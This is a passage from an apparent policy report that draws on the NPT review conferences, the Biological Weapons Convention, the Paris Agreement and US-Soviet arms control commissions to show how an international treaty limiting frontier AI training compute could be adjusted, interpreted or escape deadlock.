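The parties adopted the package without a vote, which took some careful drafting. In the text reproduced by America's Best History, the extension decision says that the treaty will continue indefinitely because "a majority exists" for that outcome. A government that disliked permanent extension could accept this as a statement of fact without saying that it agreed with the extension. The parties couldn't agree on how well states had carried out the treaty over the previous five years, so they left that assessment out.

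The extension took legal effect at once and has no end date, but the non-nuclear states received mostly political promises in return. Twenty years later, the European Leadership Network (2015), a security policy group, found that all the commitments that had secured the extension were delayed or unfulfilled. States had agreed a nuclear test ban in 1996, but it was not in force and still isn't. They had not negotiated a ban on producing material for weapons or created the Middle East zone. The non-nuclear states could complain about this at every later conference, but they could no longer threaten not to renew the treaty.

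Koremenos used the NPT as her example of a trial period that leads to a permanent agreement once states have learned how the treaty works. The later record suggests that permanence worked out less well, at least for the parties that were waiting for others to act. They might have done better to renew the treaty for another fixed term and ask for the promises again when it ended. That would have kept up the pressure, but each renewal would have put the treaty at risk.

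An AI agreement could give a similar power to its first few conferences, with a majority deciding whether to renew it and on what terms. Whether an expiry date would help depends on which states want the agreement to last. In 1995 the states that had been asked to do more were also the ones that most wanted the nuclear treaty to last, because it kept other countries from building nuclear weapons. If the leading AI states valued an agreement because it restrained their rivals, the others could ask for tighter limits as a condition of renewal, but if the leading states saw it mainly as a burden, they would be glad to let it expire.

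### From agreed steps to deadlock

The parties have held eleven review conferences and ended six of them without an agreed outcome.

| Conference | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, with national reservations attached |
| 1980 | None |
| 1985 | Final declaration that recorded disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | None |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension and related decisions, but no agreed review |
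| 2000 | Agreed review and 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | None |
| 2010 | Action plan with 64 points, but no agreed review |
| 2015 | None |
| 2022 | None |
| 2026 | None |

The parties agreed on both an assessment of the past five years and a plan for the future only in 2000. The plan's 13 steps committed the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their arsenals, making reductions irreversible and bringing the test ban into force sooner. UNIDIR quotes an observer who thought the wording was ambiguous enough "to enable all sides to claim victory". Several of the nuclear-weapon states disavowed the steps at the next conference, in 2005. Diplomats had expected that conference to fail, but according to a participant's account from Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, few had foreseen how. One state tried to block almost every attempt at consensus, on procedure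 as well as substance, and the usual alliances were divided.

In 2010 the parties reaffirmed the 13 steps as part of a much longer plan, which also called for a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone. To agree on the plan, they gave up on an agreed review, and the conference president published his own reflections instead. The Middle East conference didn't take place in 2012. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a new proposal to hold the Middle East conference, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

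At most of the conferences that succeeded, delegations relaxed their idea of what a successful document had to look like. In 1975 they attached their objections to the text instead of blocking it, and in 1985 they recorded their disagreement in the text. The 1995 conference adopted separate decisions but no final document. UNIDIR concludes that flexibility about format helps. It probably does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2000 conference succeeded with a full, traditional document and the same flexibility was available at the conferences that failed.

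### What was tried in May 2026

The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, a few months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. The United States and Israel had also recently attacked Iran, including nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards (the inspections and accounting used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use).

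Normally, three committees write reports that the president later combines. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, instead circulated a complete draft in the second week and revised it four times, according to *When the cornerstone cracks* (Wunderlich and Bandarra, 2026). This left far more time for negotiation. He kept the text short to give delegations less to argue about, and cut it from 13 pages to eight. At first he had delegations discuss the draft in open session, but the talks moved behind closed doors as the end approached, according to Saar's *No Outcome, No Excuse*.

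On the last day the parties had still not agreed on one paragraph, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one of them reject it publicly, but he decided not to. He said afterwards that no state had blocked consensus because he had never asked for it, and that he wanted to remain neutral.

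The parties also failed to save the least controversial part, the paragraphs on improving the review process. The United States proposed adopting these as a separate decision, much as the parties had adopted separate decisions in 1995. Japan supported this, but Russia and China rejected it, and China called it a selective approach to a single package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy, who was in the room, reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that a Dutch-led proposal to hold the next conference in 2030 also failed, so it will be in 2031. A preparatory meeting the year before had also failed to agree on reforming the process, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

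Observers disagree about how much of this was due to Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that each of the three recent conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House (2026), in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, agrees that review conferences are a bad place to settle current wars, but doubts that Iran was the only obstacle. Russia wanted North Korea's weapons programme left out, South Korea opposed this, and the dispute about Zaporizhzhia was unresolved.

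The drafts support Chatham House's view. To keep agreement possible, Viet had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, North Korea and much else. By the end, according to Elbahtimy, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the text. Removing one more paragraph might have allowed the conference to adopt a document, but perhaps one that required little of any state. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) found in another UNIDIR commentary, *The fault lines that persist six months on*, that the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

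The deletions included a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, along with measures to reduce the nuclear risks added by new technologies. These were among the easiest items to give up, even though the parties are supposed to consider such developments at a review conference.

### Whether failed conferences weaken the treaty

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The opposite view is that little changed. After the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the parties' legal commitments remained in place. This is legally correct, because no party's duties depend on whether a conference adopts a document.

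It is also hard to find damage from failed conferences in the longer record. In 2015 the European Leadership Network compared successful and failed conferences and found "no discernible correlation" with what happened afterwards in nuclear policy. For example, the 1990 conference failed, but South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty in the next two years. The 2000 conference was the most successful, but North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years later. With so few conferences, a weak effect could easily go unnoticed, but a strong one ought to be visible by now.

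Elbahtimy calls the reassuring view "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and its members' continued investment as well as its text, and that three failures in a row, which had never happened before, show that authority and investment are both declining. One sign of this decline is New Zealand's warning at the 2026 conference that some states might be reconsidering their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Another, described by Wunderlich and Bandarra, is that states frustrated with the NPT have taken their work elsewhere, for instance to a separate 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and to a UN conference on the Middle East zone.

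However, the same events could have caused both the failed conferences and the weaker commitment. An agreed conference document would probably not have dissuaded a government that wants nuclear weapons because its neighbour has been invaded. Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence points to Ukraine, Iran, Libya and North Korea as cases that made nuclear weapons look like better protection than diplomatic guarantees, and the review process was not to blame for any of them.

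Ending a review conference without agreement can also be better than adopting a bad text. Saar reports that Mexico, Austria and others rejected the final draft's wording on disarmament and warned against treating it as a precedent, because they didn't want to dilute what the parties had agreed in 2000 and 2010. Some passages no longer "reaffirmed" earlier commitments but only "recalled" them. If the conference had adopted that text, the nuclear-weapon states could have cited it later as the current consensus.

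Repeated failure to agree at review conferences seems to have left the NPT's central ban intact while preventing the parties from adding anything to it since 2010. The NPT can survive that because its main rule, that no more states may acquire nuclear weapons, doesn't go out of date, whereas a compute threshold does. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit would be 243 times too high after five years, so even successful review conferences every five years would be too slow. After 16 years without agreement, the limit would be about 43 million times too high, though the treaty containing it would still be fully in force.

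Shorter intervals, such as the three-year reviews in some drafted AI agreements, would reduce the first problem but would not prevent deadlock. Drafters could discourage states from blocking agreement by requiring the president to put a final text to the conference, so that any state that objects has to do so openly. They could also let the parties adopt each section separately without first needing consensus to split the text, the step that failed in 2026. Neither rule would make the United States and Iran agree, but the second might have saved the reforms that had little to do with either country.

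### The biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The BWC began with a larger verification gap than the NPT because it has no inspectors and no agency to check compliance. Its parties have tried to fill that gap through review conferences, with limited results.

In 1986 the second review conference created confidence-building measures, under which each government is supposed to report every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Later conferences expanded them. Because the measures are political commitments, the parties could start reporting without ratifying anything, but they could also ignore the measures. For decades fewer than half filed a report in a typical year, and nobody was assigned to check the reports.

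The parties then tried to negotiate a binding protocol with declarations and inspections. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* reports that in early 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, views still "diverged widely" on many points of the draft. The chair offered a compromise text, but in July 2001 the United States rejected both the text and the approach behind it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

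The American objection partly applies to AI. A small laboratory can make a biological weapon with equipment that also has ordinary uses, so inspectors may find nothing even at a site where weapons were made. Large training runs are easier to find for now, because they need large data centres. But AI companies would be at least as worried about their secrets as drug companies were.

In December 2022 the parties tried again and set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which was allowed to consider legally binding measures. Kazakhstan (2024) submitted one of the more ambitious proposals, a draft statute for an international agency that would run the confidence-building measures and help with UN investigations of suspected attacks. The group was working on a smaller package, with one body to review scientific developments and another to coordinate assistance, but in December 2024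 it failed to reach consensus on even that. So almost 50 years after the convention entered into force, its parties still had no standing scientific panel of the kind that has informed every adjustment of the Montreal Protocol.

### How old words covered new biology

The convention has nevertheless kept up with biology much better than this record suggests, because Article I defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of diseases. It bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their type and quantity have no justification for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous virus to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

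The wording of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, before genetic engineering was a practical technique. In 2002 researchers built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by post. A treaty that banned "the cultivation of poliovirus" might not have covered this method, but Article I applies regardless of how a virus is made.

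The review conferences have repeatedly clarified the scope of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2016, the parties declared that it unequivocally covers agents that are "naturally or artificially created or altered", as well as their components, and applies to "all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences" and other relevant fields, as UNODA's *Science and technology* records. No government had to ratify this declaration. It only made explicit what the treaty's text already covered, which is probably why all the parties could agree to it.

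Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and keeping biological weapons, but doesn't mention using them. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". An amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it, and might have implied that the convention had allowed use until then. The review conference instead reaffirmed that use already violates the convention, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. This understanding gave every party the same rule immediately.

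The same conference dealt with a deadline that had already passed for states joining late. Article II gave states nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy their weapons. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* recognises that a state joining after that must have destroyed its weapons by the time it joins. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for a state that joins with models above the limit already in its data centres, and its drafters would do better to include it in the original text.

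Agreement on how to interpret a treaty doesn't show whether the parties are complying with it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 65 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. At the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention the following year, it joined the other parties in agreeing that Article I was broad enough to cover recent science. Its secret weapons programme, which violated the convention, continued throughout the 1980s.

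### When an agreed interpretation counts in law

The legal basis for agreed interpretations is Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account, together with the treaty's context, any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation or application, and any later practice that shows they agree on its meaning.

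In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published conclusions on agreed interpretations of treaties. The conclusions aren't binding, but courts and governments take them seriously. An agreed interpretation can take any form and doesn't have to be legally binding in its own right. A decision at a conference of the parties can qualify, even if the parties adopted it by consensus, as long as it expresses real agreement on what the treaty means. Its weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is.

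Consensus at a review conference does not by itself show that every party accepts an interpretation, because a government may stay silent to avoid a quarrel and some parties do not attend. Flatoff and Kimball count diplomats from 130 states at the 2026 NPT conference, so about 60 parties were absent. The Commission says that silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. The secretariat of an AI agreement could make such acceptance easier to show by sending each proposed interpretation to every party, with an explanation of its effect and a deadline for replies.

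A majority of parties can say what it thinks a treaty means, but it can't use Article 31(3) to impose that meaning on a state that disagrees, as the International Court of Justice's 2014 whaling judgment shows. Australia had challenged Japan's research whaling, relying partly on International Whaling Commission resolutions that urged members to use methods that don't kill whales. The court held that these resolutions were not an agreed interpretation because some had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. Japan lost the case on other grounds.

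The 13 steps of 2000 also show why clarity matters. The nuclear-weapon states had agreed to them by consensus, so other governments could argue that the steps explained what Article VI requires. But the wording was deliberately ambiguous in places, and much of it described new actions, so the nuclear-weapon states could reply that they had made political promises and had not defined an existing duty. The understanding that using biological weapons violates the BWC is much harder to dispute in this way, because it covers a single point and refers to a ban that every party had already accepted.

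### Settling what counts as training

Some of the most damaging gaps in an AI treaty would be questions of this sort. Suppose a treaty bans "training" a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer uses $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to build a model and another $4 \times 10^{24}$ to improve its reasoning, then claims that only the first stage was training. If the parties agree that training includes all computation used to change a model's internal settings, the total is $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ and the developer is over the limit. The parties could also agree on whether several linked runs count as one, or whether computation used to generate training data counts. They could settle such questions at a single meeting, and the new reading would apply to all of them.

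The parties could choose among several reasonable meanings of the word "training", but they could not agree that $10^{25}$ means $10^{24}$, because a number has only one meaning. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that states can amend a treaty through their practice alone. All the parties together can still change a treaty by a new agreement, but that agreement would have to meet whatever requirements the treaty and their own constitutions set for amendments. A legislature that had approved one limit could fairly object if its government accepted a limit ten times lower and called it an interpretation.

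Drafters could partly avoid this problem by putting the underlying standard in the treaty. An article might ban training any model "likely to give substantial help in making a biological weapon". At each conference, the parties could then agree how much computation they currently take as evidence that a model falls into that class. They could lower the figure as algorithms improved, without changing the standard. Article I of the BWC has kept up with new techniques in a similar way.

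A figure set by agreed interpretation would be a weaker limit than one in an annex, though. A developer could argue that its model was harmless despite exceeding the figure, and a court asked to impose a criminal penalty might well accept that argument. Each later interpretation would also need the agreement of all the parties, so a leading state could block any new figure, just as it could veto an amendment. Earlier interpretations would at least stand. At the BWC's 2022 review conference, the parties could not agree on an article-by-article review and so adopted no new understandings of Article I, but those from 2016 still apply.

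## Raising national pledges in five-year cycles: the Paris Agreement

When a change needs everyone's agreement, one state can hold it up. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, avoids this by letting each party set its own target. Other parties don't vote on the target and so can't block it, and a party can tighten it without the ratifications that delayed the Doha Amendment for eight years. The negotiators hoped that regular deadlines and public comparison would make each round of targets stricter than the last, an arrangement usually called a ratchet.

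### From one pledge to the next

Article 4.9 of the Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a pledge (formally a "nationally determined contribution") every five years. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 also lets a party revise its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". That wording favours stricter targets but doesn't expressly forbid weaker ones, and in 2017 American officials argued over whether it allowed a country to weaken its pledge.

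Under Article 13, parties also report on their emissions and progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". The climate secretariat has published its first synthesis of these reports, according to IISD. Some parties had still not sent in a first report almost two years after the deadline.

Under Article 14, the parties hold a global stocktake every five years to assess their collective progress rather than each country's. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. That article adds that the next major UN scientific assessment may not be ready in time for it.

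The full cycle is slow. The 2023 stocktake was meant to inform pledges due in February 2025, most of which set targets for 2035. A discovery made in 2024 came too late for that stocktake, but it can influence the one in 2028 and then the pledges due in 2030, which should set targets for 2040. A government can act sooner, but the cycle does not require it to.

### What binds a party and what it only intends

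Parties are legally bound to prepare a pledge, submit it and report on it, but not to reach the target. Article 4.2 describes the pledge as one that the party "intends to achieve", and obliges the party to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. A country that adopts serious measures and still misses its target therefore hasn't necessarily broken the agreement, whereas one that submits no pledge has.

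The negotiators deliberately avoided making the targets legally binding. On the last day in Paris, the United States noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and had it changed to "should". A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which President Obama was very unlikely to get.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice narrowed states' discretion in an advisory opinion on their climate obligations. It held unanimously that the parties must submit successive pledges, each more ambitious than the last, that together are capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the agreement's phrase "will represent a progression" created a duty or only an expectation, and the Court treated it as a duty. It also held that each party must exercise due diligence, meaning a serious effort in line with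 its responsibilities and means. A rich country that set a trivial target and met it could therefore be in breach.

An advisory opinion isn't binding, however, and the Court did not say how much any particular country must cut. The collective test is especially hard to apply to one government. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that current pledges would cut global emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP's lowest pathway back to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut. The pledges together fall short by at least 30 percentage points, but every party can claim that others should make up the difference.

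### Late pledges and a conference without an outcome

Parties are supposed to submit their pledges nine to twelve months before the conference that will consider them, according to the UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025). For the third round, that put the deadline in February 2025, and only 13 of the 195 parties met it.

| Date | Parties with a new pledge |
|---|---|
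| February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 60, including pledges only announced |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 |

The September figure comes from Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025) and the next from Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025). The number almost doubled in the six weeks before the 2025 conference opened, so governments seem to have responded more to the prospect of attending without a new pledge than to the formal deadline. This is some evidence for the pressure the design relies on. But 31 of the remaining 194 parties still had no new pledge 21 months after the deadline. A committee can take up such cases but can only offer help.

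The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, almost 50 hours late, without an overall agreement. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the last draft, which didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). A draft from six days before the end, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), would have urged parties without a new pledge to submit one as soon as possible. Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Russia, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

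The parties did adopt 46 narrower decisions, on matters such as carbon markets and the running of a climate fund, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The 163 pledges still stand, and the next round is still due in 2030. Under the Paris Agreement, governments can tighten their own targets even when they disagree over a declaration. This is an advantage over the nuclear treaty's review conferences, where a deadlock means that nobody takes on new commitments.

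### How much projected warming has changed

Every year UNEP publishes two kinds of projection, one assuming that governments continue their current policies and the other that they carry out their pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition allow a comparison across the three rounds. The emissions figures in the table come from separate calculations by the UN climate secretariat.

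| | Around the time of Paris | After the second round | After the third round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | Just under 4°C | 3.1°C | 2.8°C |
| Warming by 2100 if parties fulfil their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Emissions compared with 2019 | 20–48% higher by 2035, from projections before Paris | About the same in 2030 | 6–9% lower by 2035 |

Projected warming has fallen substantially since 2015 by every measure, but the third round of pledges contributed very little of that improvement. In 2025 UNEP lowered its projection of warming under national pledges by about 0.3°C, to 2.3–2.5°C. About 0.1°C of that reduction came from changes in method, and UNEP warned that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. That left about 0.1°C from everything else governments had done or promised over the year.

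The 2026 projection no longer shows even that improvement. UNEP says the projection rose to 2.6°C because the United States left the agreement and because estimates of past emissions were revised. Pledges submitted since the previous report made a negligible difference, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess governments' climate plans, reaches a similar conclusion in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Its projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets was 2.6°C both before and after the third round of pledges.

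In 2025 the UN expected national pledges to cut emissions by 10% between 2019 and 2035. In 2026 it expected a cut of 6%, or 9% if countries also met the targets they had made conditional, for example on receiving money. The lower figures don't mean that governments had weakened their promises, because the earlier estimate included the United States and used modelling to fill in the many pledges that had not yet arrived (The Straits Times, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, 2026).

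A change in accounting also explains why the gap between pledges and policies has narrowed. UNEP used to count the emissions level the United States had pledged and now counts the level its policies are likely to produce. Leaving out a pledge that the government was not going to meet makes the remaining pledges look more credible, but it does not reduce emissions.

The effect of cheaper technology is harder to separate from that of the agreement. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times as fast as UNEP's scenarios projected that year, and renewable capacity as a whole three times as fast. Some of the fall in the current-policy projection would have happened without an agreement, because solar power became cheap enough to compete with coal. But subsidies helped make it cheap. Some of them, such as Germany's, began long before Paris, while others were part of governments' efforts to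 meet their pledges.

UNEP's 2026 report also reviews more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. On average, the electricity-sector policies cut emissions by 9% compared with what would otherwise have happened. This is good evidence that the policies work, but not that governments adopted them because of Paris. The agreement probably helped during its first years, when governments made their first net-zero commitments, but no one can say by how much. The evidence that the ratchet has since weakened is stronger.

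### Why governments promise more than they do

The pledges have to overcome free-riding. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of $3 billion. Each cut brings every one of the ten countries $1 billion in benefits. If all ten make the cut, each comes out $7 billion ahead. But whatever the others do, a country is $2 billion better off if it doesn't cut, because it saves $3 billion and loses only $1 billion in benefits. The Paris Agreement has no penalty to prevent this, so in this example it works only if each government would give up more than $2 billion to avoid public embarrassment.

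Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the effect of such embarrassment in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. Groups played a game for real money in which everyone gained from the group's contributions but each member had a reason to hold back. Each group set a collective target, then its members pledged amounts, and then they decided what to contribute. In some groups, members also reviewed each other's behaviour, with no financial penalty for a bad review. Reviews led groups to set higher targets and members to pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

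The experiment may underestimate the effect of review, because people in a laboratory have much less at stake than a government whose voters and newspapers will notice a broken promise. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) asked climate experts about the effect of criticism on governments in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*. The experts expected criticism to work best on countries with strong political institutions, a concerned public, and ambitious and credible pledges, but those countries probably need it least.

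Countries also started from very different positions. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2020) compared the ambition of first-round pledges. More democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change tended to pledge more, while countries with larger economies or more income from coal tended to pledge less. These are correlations, and they cover only first-round pledges, not how much countries later raised them. But a country's coal industry persists between rounds, so the same interests may well hold back later pledges.

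In the latest round, Mexico was the only G20 member to strengthen its 2030 target. The others that submitted pledges set targets for 2035 and left their 2030 targets unchanged. A country that does this can still claim progression as long as its 2035 target is stricter than its 2030 one, even if its emissions fall no faster than before.

Article 4.3 compares each pledge only with the same country's previous one, which also gives governments a reason to start low. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A factory manager who beats this year's quota will get a higher one next year, so the manager may prefer to hold back. Similarly, a government that pledges a 10% cut and later 15% has shown progression, whereas one that starts at 40% has less room to improve. Meeting a pledge therefore doesn't always show that it was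 ambitious. Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, and India can do so even if its emissions rise, because its target is relative to the size of its economy.

### The United States leaves twice

The United States has tested the design more severely than any other party, by leaving twice. It joined in 2016 by presidential decision, without a Senate vote. President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but Article 28 barred any party from giving notice until three years after the agreement entered into force and then required another year's wait. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, in February 2021. Trump gave notice a second time in January 2025. Only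 the one-year wait still applied, so the country left on 27 January 2026, according to Climate Resource's *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections* (2026).

Supporters of the design can point out that the United States is the only country to have withdrawn from the Paris Agreement (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Other governments didn't have to renegotiate anything when it left or when it returned. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, did worse on membership. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left when it was going to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that misses its target can stay and make a new pledge.

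Each American pledge was also higher than the last, but none of them constrained a government that disagreed with it. The United States promised to cut its emissions 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, then 50–52% by 2030, and then 61–66% by 2035. It submitted all three pledges under presidents who wanted climate action. The last dates from December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, and had no force once the country left the agreement.

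American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the total increase among countries whose emissions grew, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The United States was still a party to the agreement that year, and UNEP attributes the rise to higher demand for electricity and a rebound in coal power, not to the withdrawal. The lead author on UNEP's report expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. In the same article, the climate scientist Johan Rockström says he thinks the true effect is larger because other nations relax their efforts when the largest historical emitter does little. He may be right, but there is little evidence for this so far. All the other G20 members except Argentina and Saudi Arabia have submitted targets for 2035. Climate Action Tracker also finds that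 collective progress had stalled by 2021, when the United States was back in the agreement and raising its pledge, so its second departure can't have started the stall.

The agreement can therefore survive the loss of a major power, partly because it requires so little of the remaining parties. Because parties choose their own obligations, membership and compliance are poor measures of the treaty's effect. A better measure is whether it leads parties to do things they would otherwise have avoided, and it appears not to have done this for the United States since 2025.

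### When one party's excess can't be undone

Weak pledges do less damage in climate policy than they would in an AI agreement, because emissions add up gradually. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. No single country's missed target decides the outcome. If nine of ten equal emitters halve their emissions and the tenth does nothing, the total still falls by 45%, and the tenth can make cuts later. Some climate damage is irreversible, however, and returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which may not be feasible.

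With advanced AI, a single state's refusal to take part might leave most of the danger in place. Suppose ten states each run an unrestricted AI programme, and each programme has an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40%, and it falls to 5% if nine states stop, so partial restraint helps a great deal. Now suppose the leading state's programme has a 30% chance of disaster and each of the others has a 1% chance. If the other nine stop, the total risk falls only from 36% to 30%. A system of voluntary pledges would look successful because nine of the ten states had complied, but it would have removed little of the danger. Since the disaster would be irreversible, later pledges could not make up for the failure.

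Progression is also a poor rule for compute thresholds. Suppose a government pledges to allow no training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP and lowers this limit to $5 \times 10^{25}$ five years later. If algorithms have meanwhile become three times as efficient every year, a training run at the new limit can match one that would have taken about $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP at the time of the first pledge. The government has in effect loosened its limit more than a hundredfold while satisfying a rule like Article 4.3. An AI agreement would have to compare pledges by the capability they permit, which is much harder to measure than compute.

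An AI agreement also could not safely begin with whatever each government was already willing to do. Finke makes a related argument about the Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol and committed its parties to research before they had agreed on any limits. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke wants restrictions in place from the first stage and would leave the conditions for relaxing them until later.

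Pledges would suit tasks where each country's effort adds to the total and a shortfall does limited harm, such as funding safety research or training inspectors. They could also supplement a binding compute threshold. Every party would have to obey the limit in the annex, and any party could pledge to stay further below it. Willing states could then move first, though a leading state would have little reason to join them unless its rival did too.

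Drafters could also give the deadline a consequence that Paris lacks. If a party submitted no new pledge on time, its existing one might automatically tighten by a fixed proportion, much as the 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled a cut that would take effect unless the parties stopped it. Under this rule, the 182 parties that missed the February 2025 deadline would have faced stricter targets the next day, so most would probably have submitted something on time, though perhaps only the weakest pledge that would stop the automatic cut. The treaty would therefore also need a minimum for what counts as a new pledge. The parties would have to negotiate that minimum, and the leading states would again want a veto.

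## Adjusting and leaving a treaty between two rivals

An agreement between only the United States and China would give each of them a veto, because neither could be outvoted. It would avoid the larger treaties' problems of waiting for dozens of indifferent governments to ratify and of having some parties bound by the old text and others by the new one. But either government could block a tighter limit, and the treaty would end if either left. The closest precedents are the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia.

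### What a joint commission can change

Three of those treaties each set up a joint commission. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side would feel it had to build more missiles to overcome them. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited the missiles, bombers and warheads themselves.

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty let the two governments use a Standing Consultative Commission to "agree upon procedures and dates for destruction or dismantling" of excess systems (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). They could also use it to discuss compliance, changes in the strategic situation and possible amendments. The treaty barred both sides from testing other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, "in an ABM mode", but didn't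 define the phrase. The American delegation had given its own definition in 1972, which didn't bind the Soviet Union. In November 1978 the two sides agreed on a common definition through the commission, and neither legislature had to approve it.

START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could agree on measures to "improve the viability and effectiveness of the Treaty". A legal analysis, *START I*, explains that the parties could use the commission to change the treaty's technical protocol without the formal amendment procedure. The commission's first agreement, in October 1992, adapted its own rules to the break-up of the Soviet Union, which had turned a two-party treaty into one with five parties. If the United States and at least one other party signed an agreement, the rest had 30 days to object, and silence counted as consent unless a party that had signed insisted on explicit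 replies. The new rules applied provisionally from signature, while START I was still awaiting ratification.

New START replaced that body with the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Article XV(2), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *New START* (2010), let the commission agree on changes to the protocol "that do not affect substantive rights or obligations under this Treaty". The Bilateral Consultative Commission's first published agreement, *Agreement Number 1* (2012), covers how each side should demonstrate its equipment for playing back missile test data. In October 2015 the sixth agreement replaced a sentence of the protocol to give the parties 120 days from the start of each year to discuss exchanges of that data, and the change took effect on signature.

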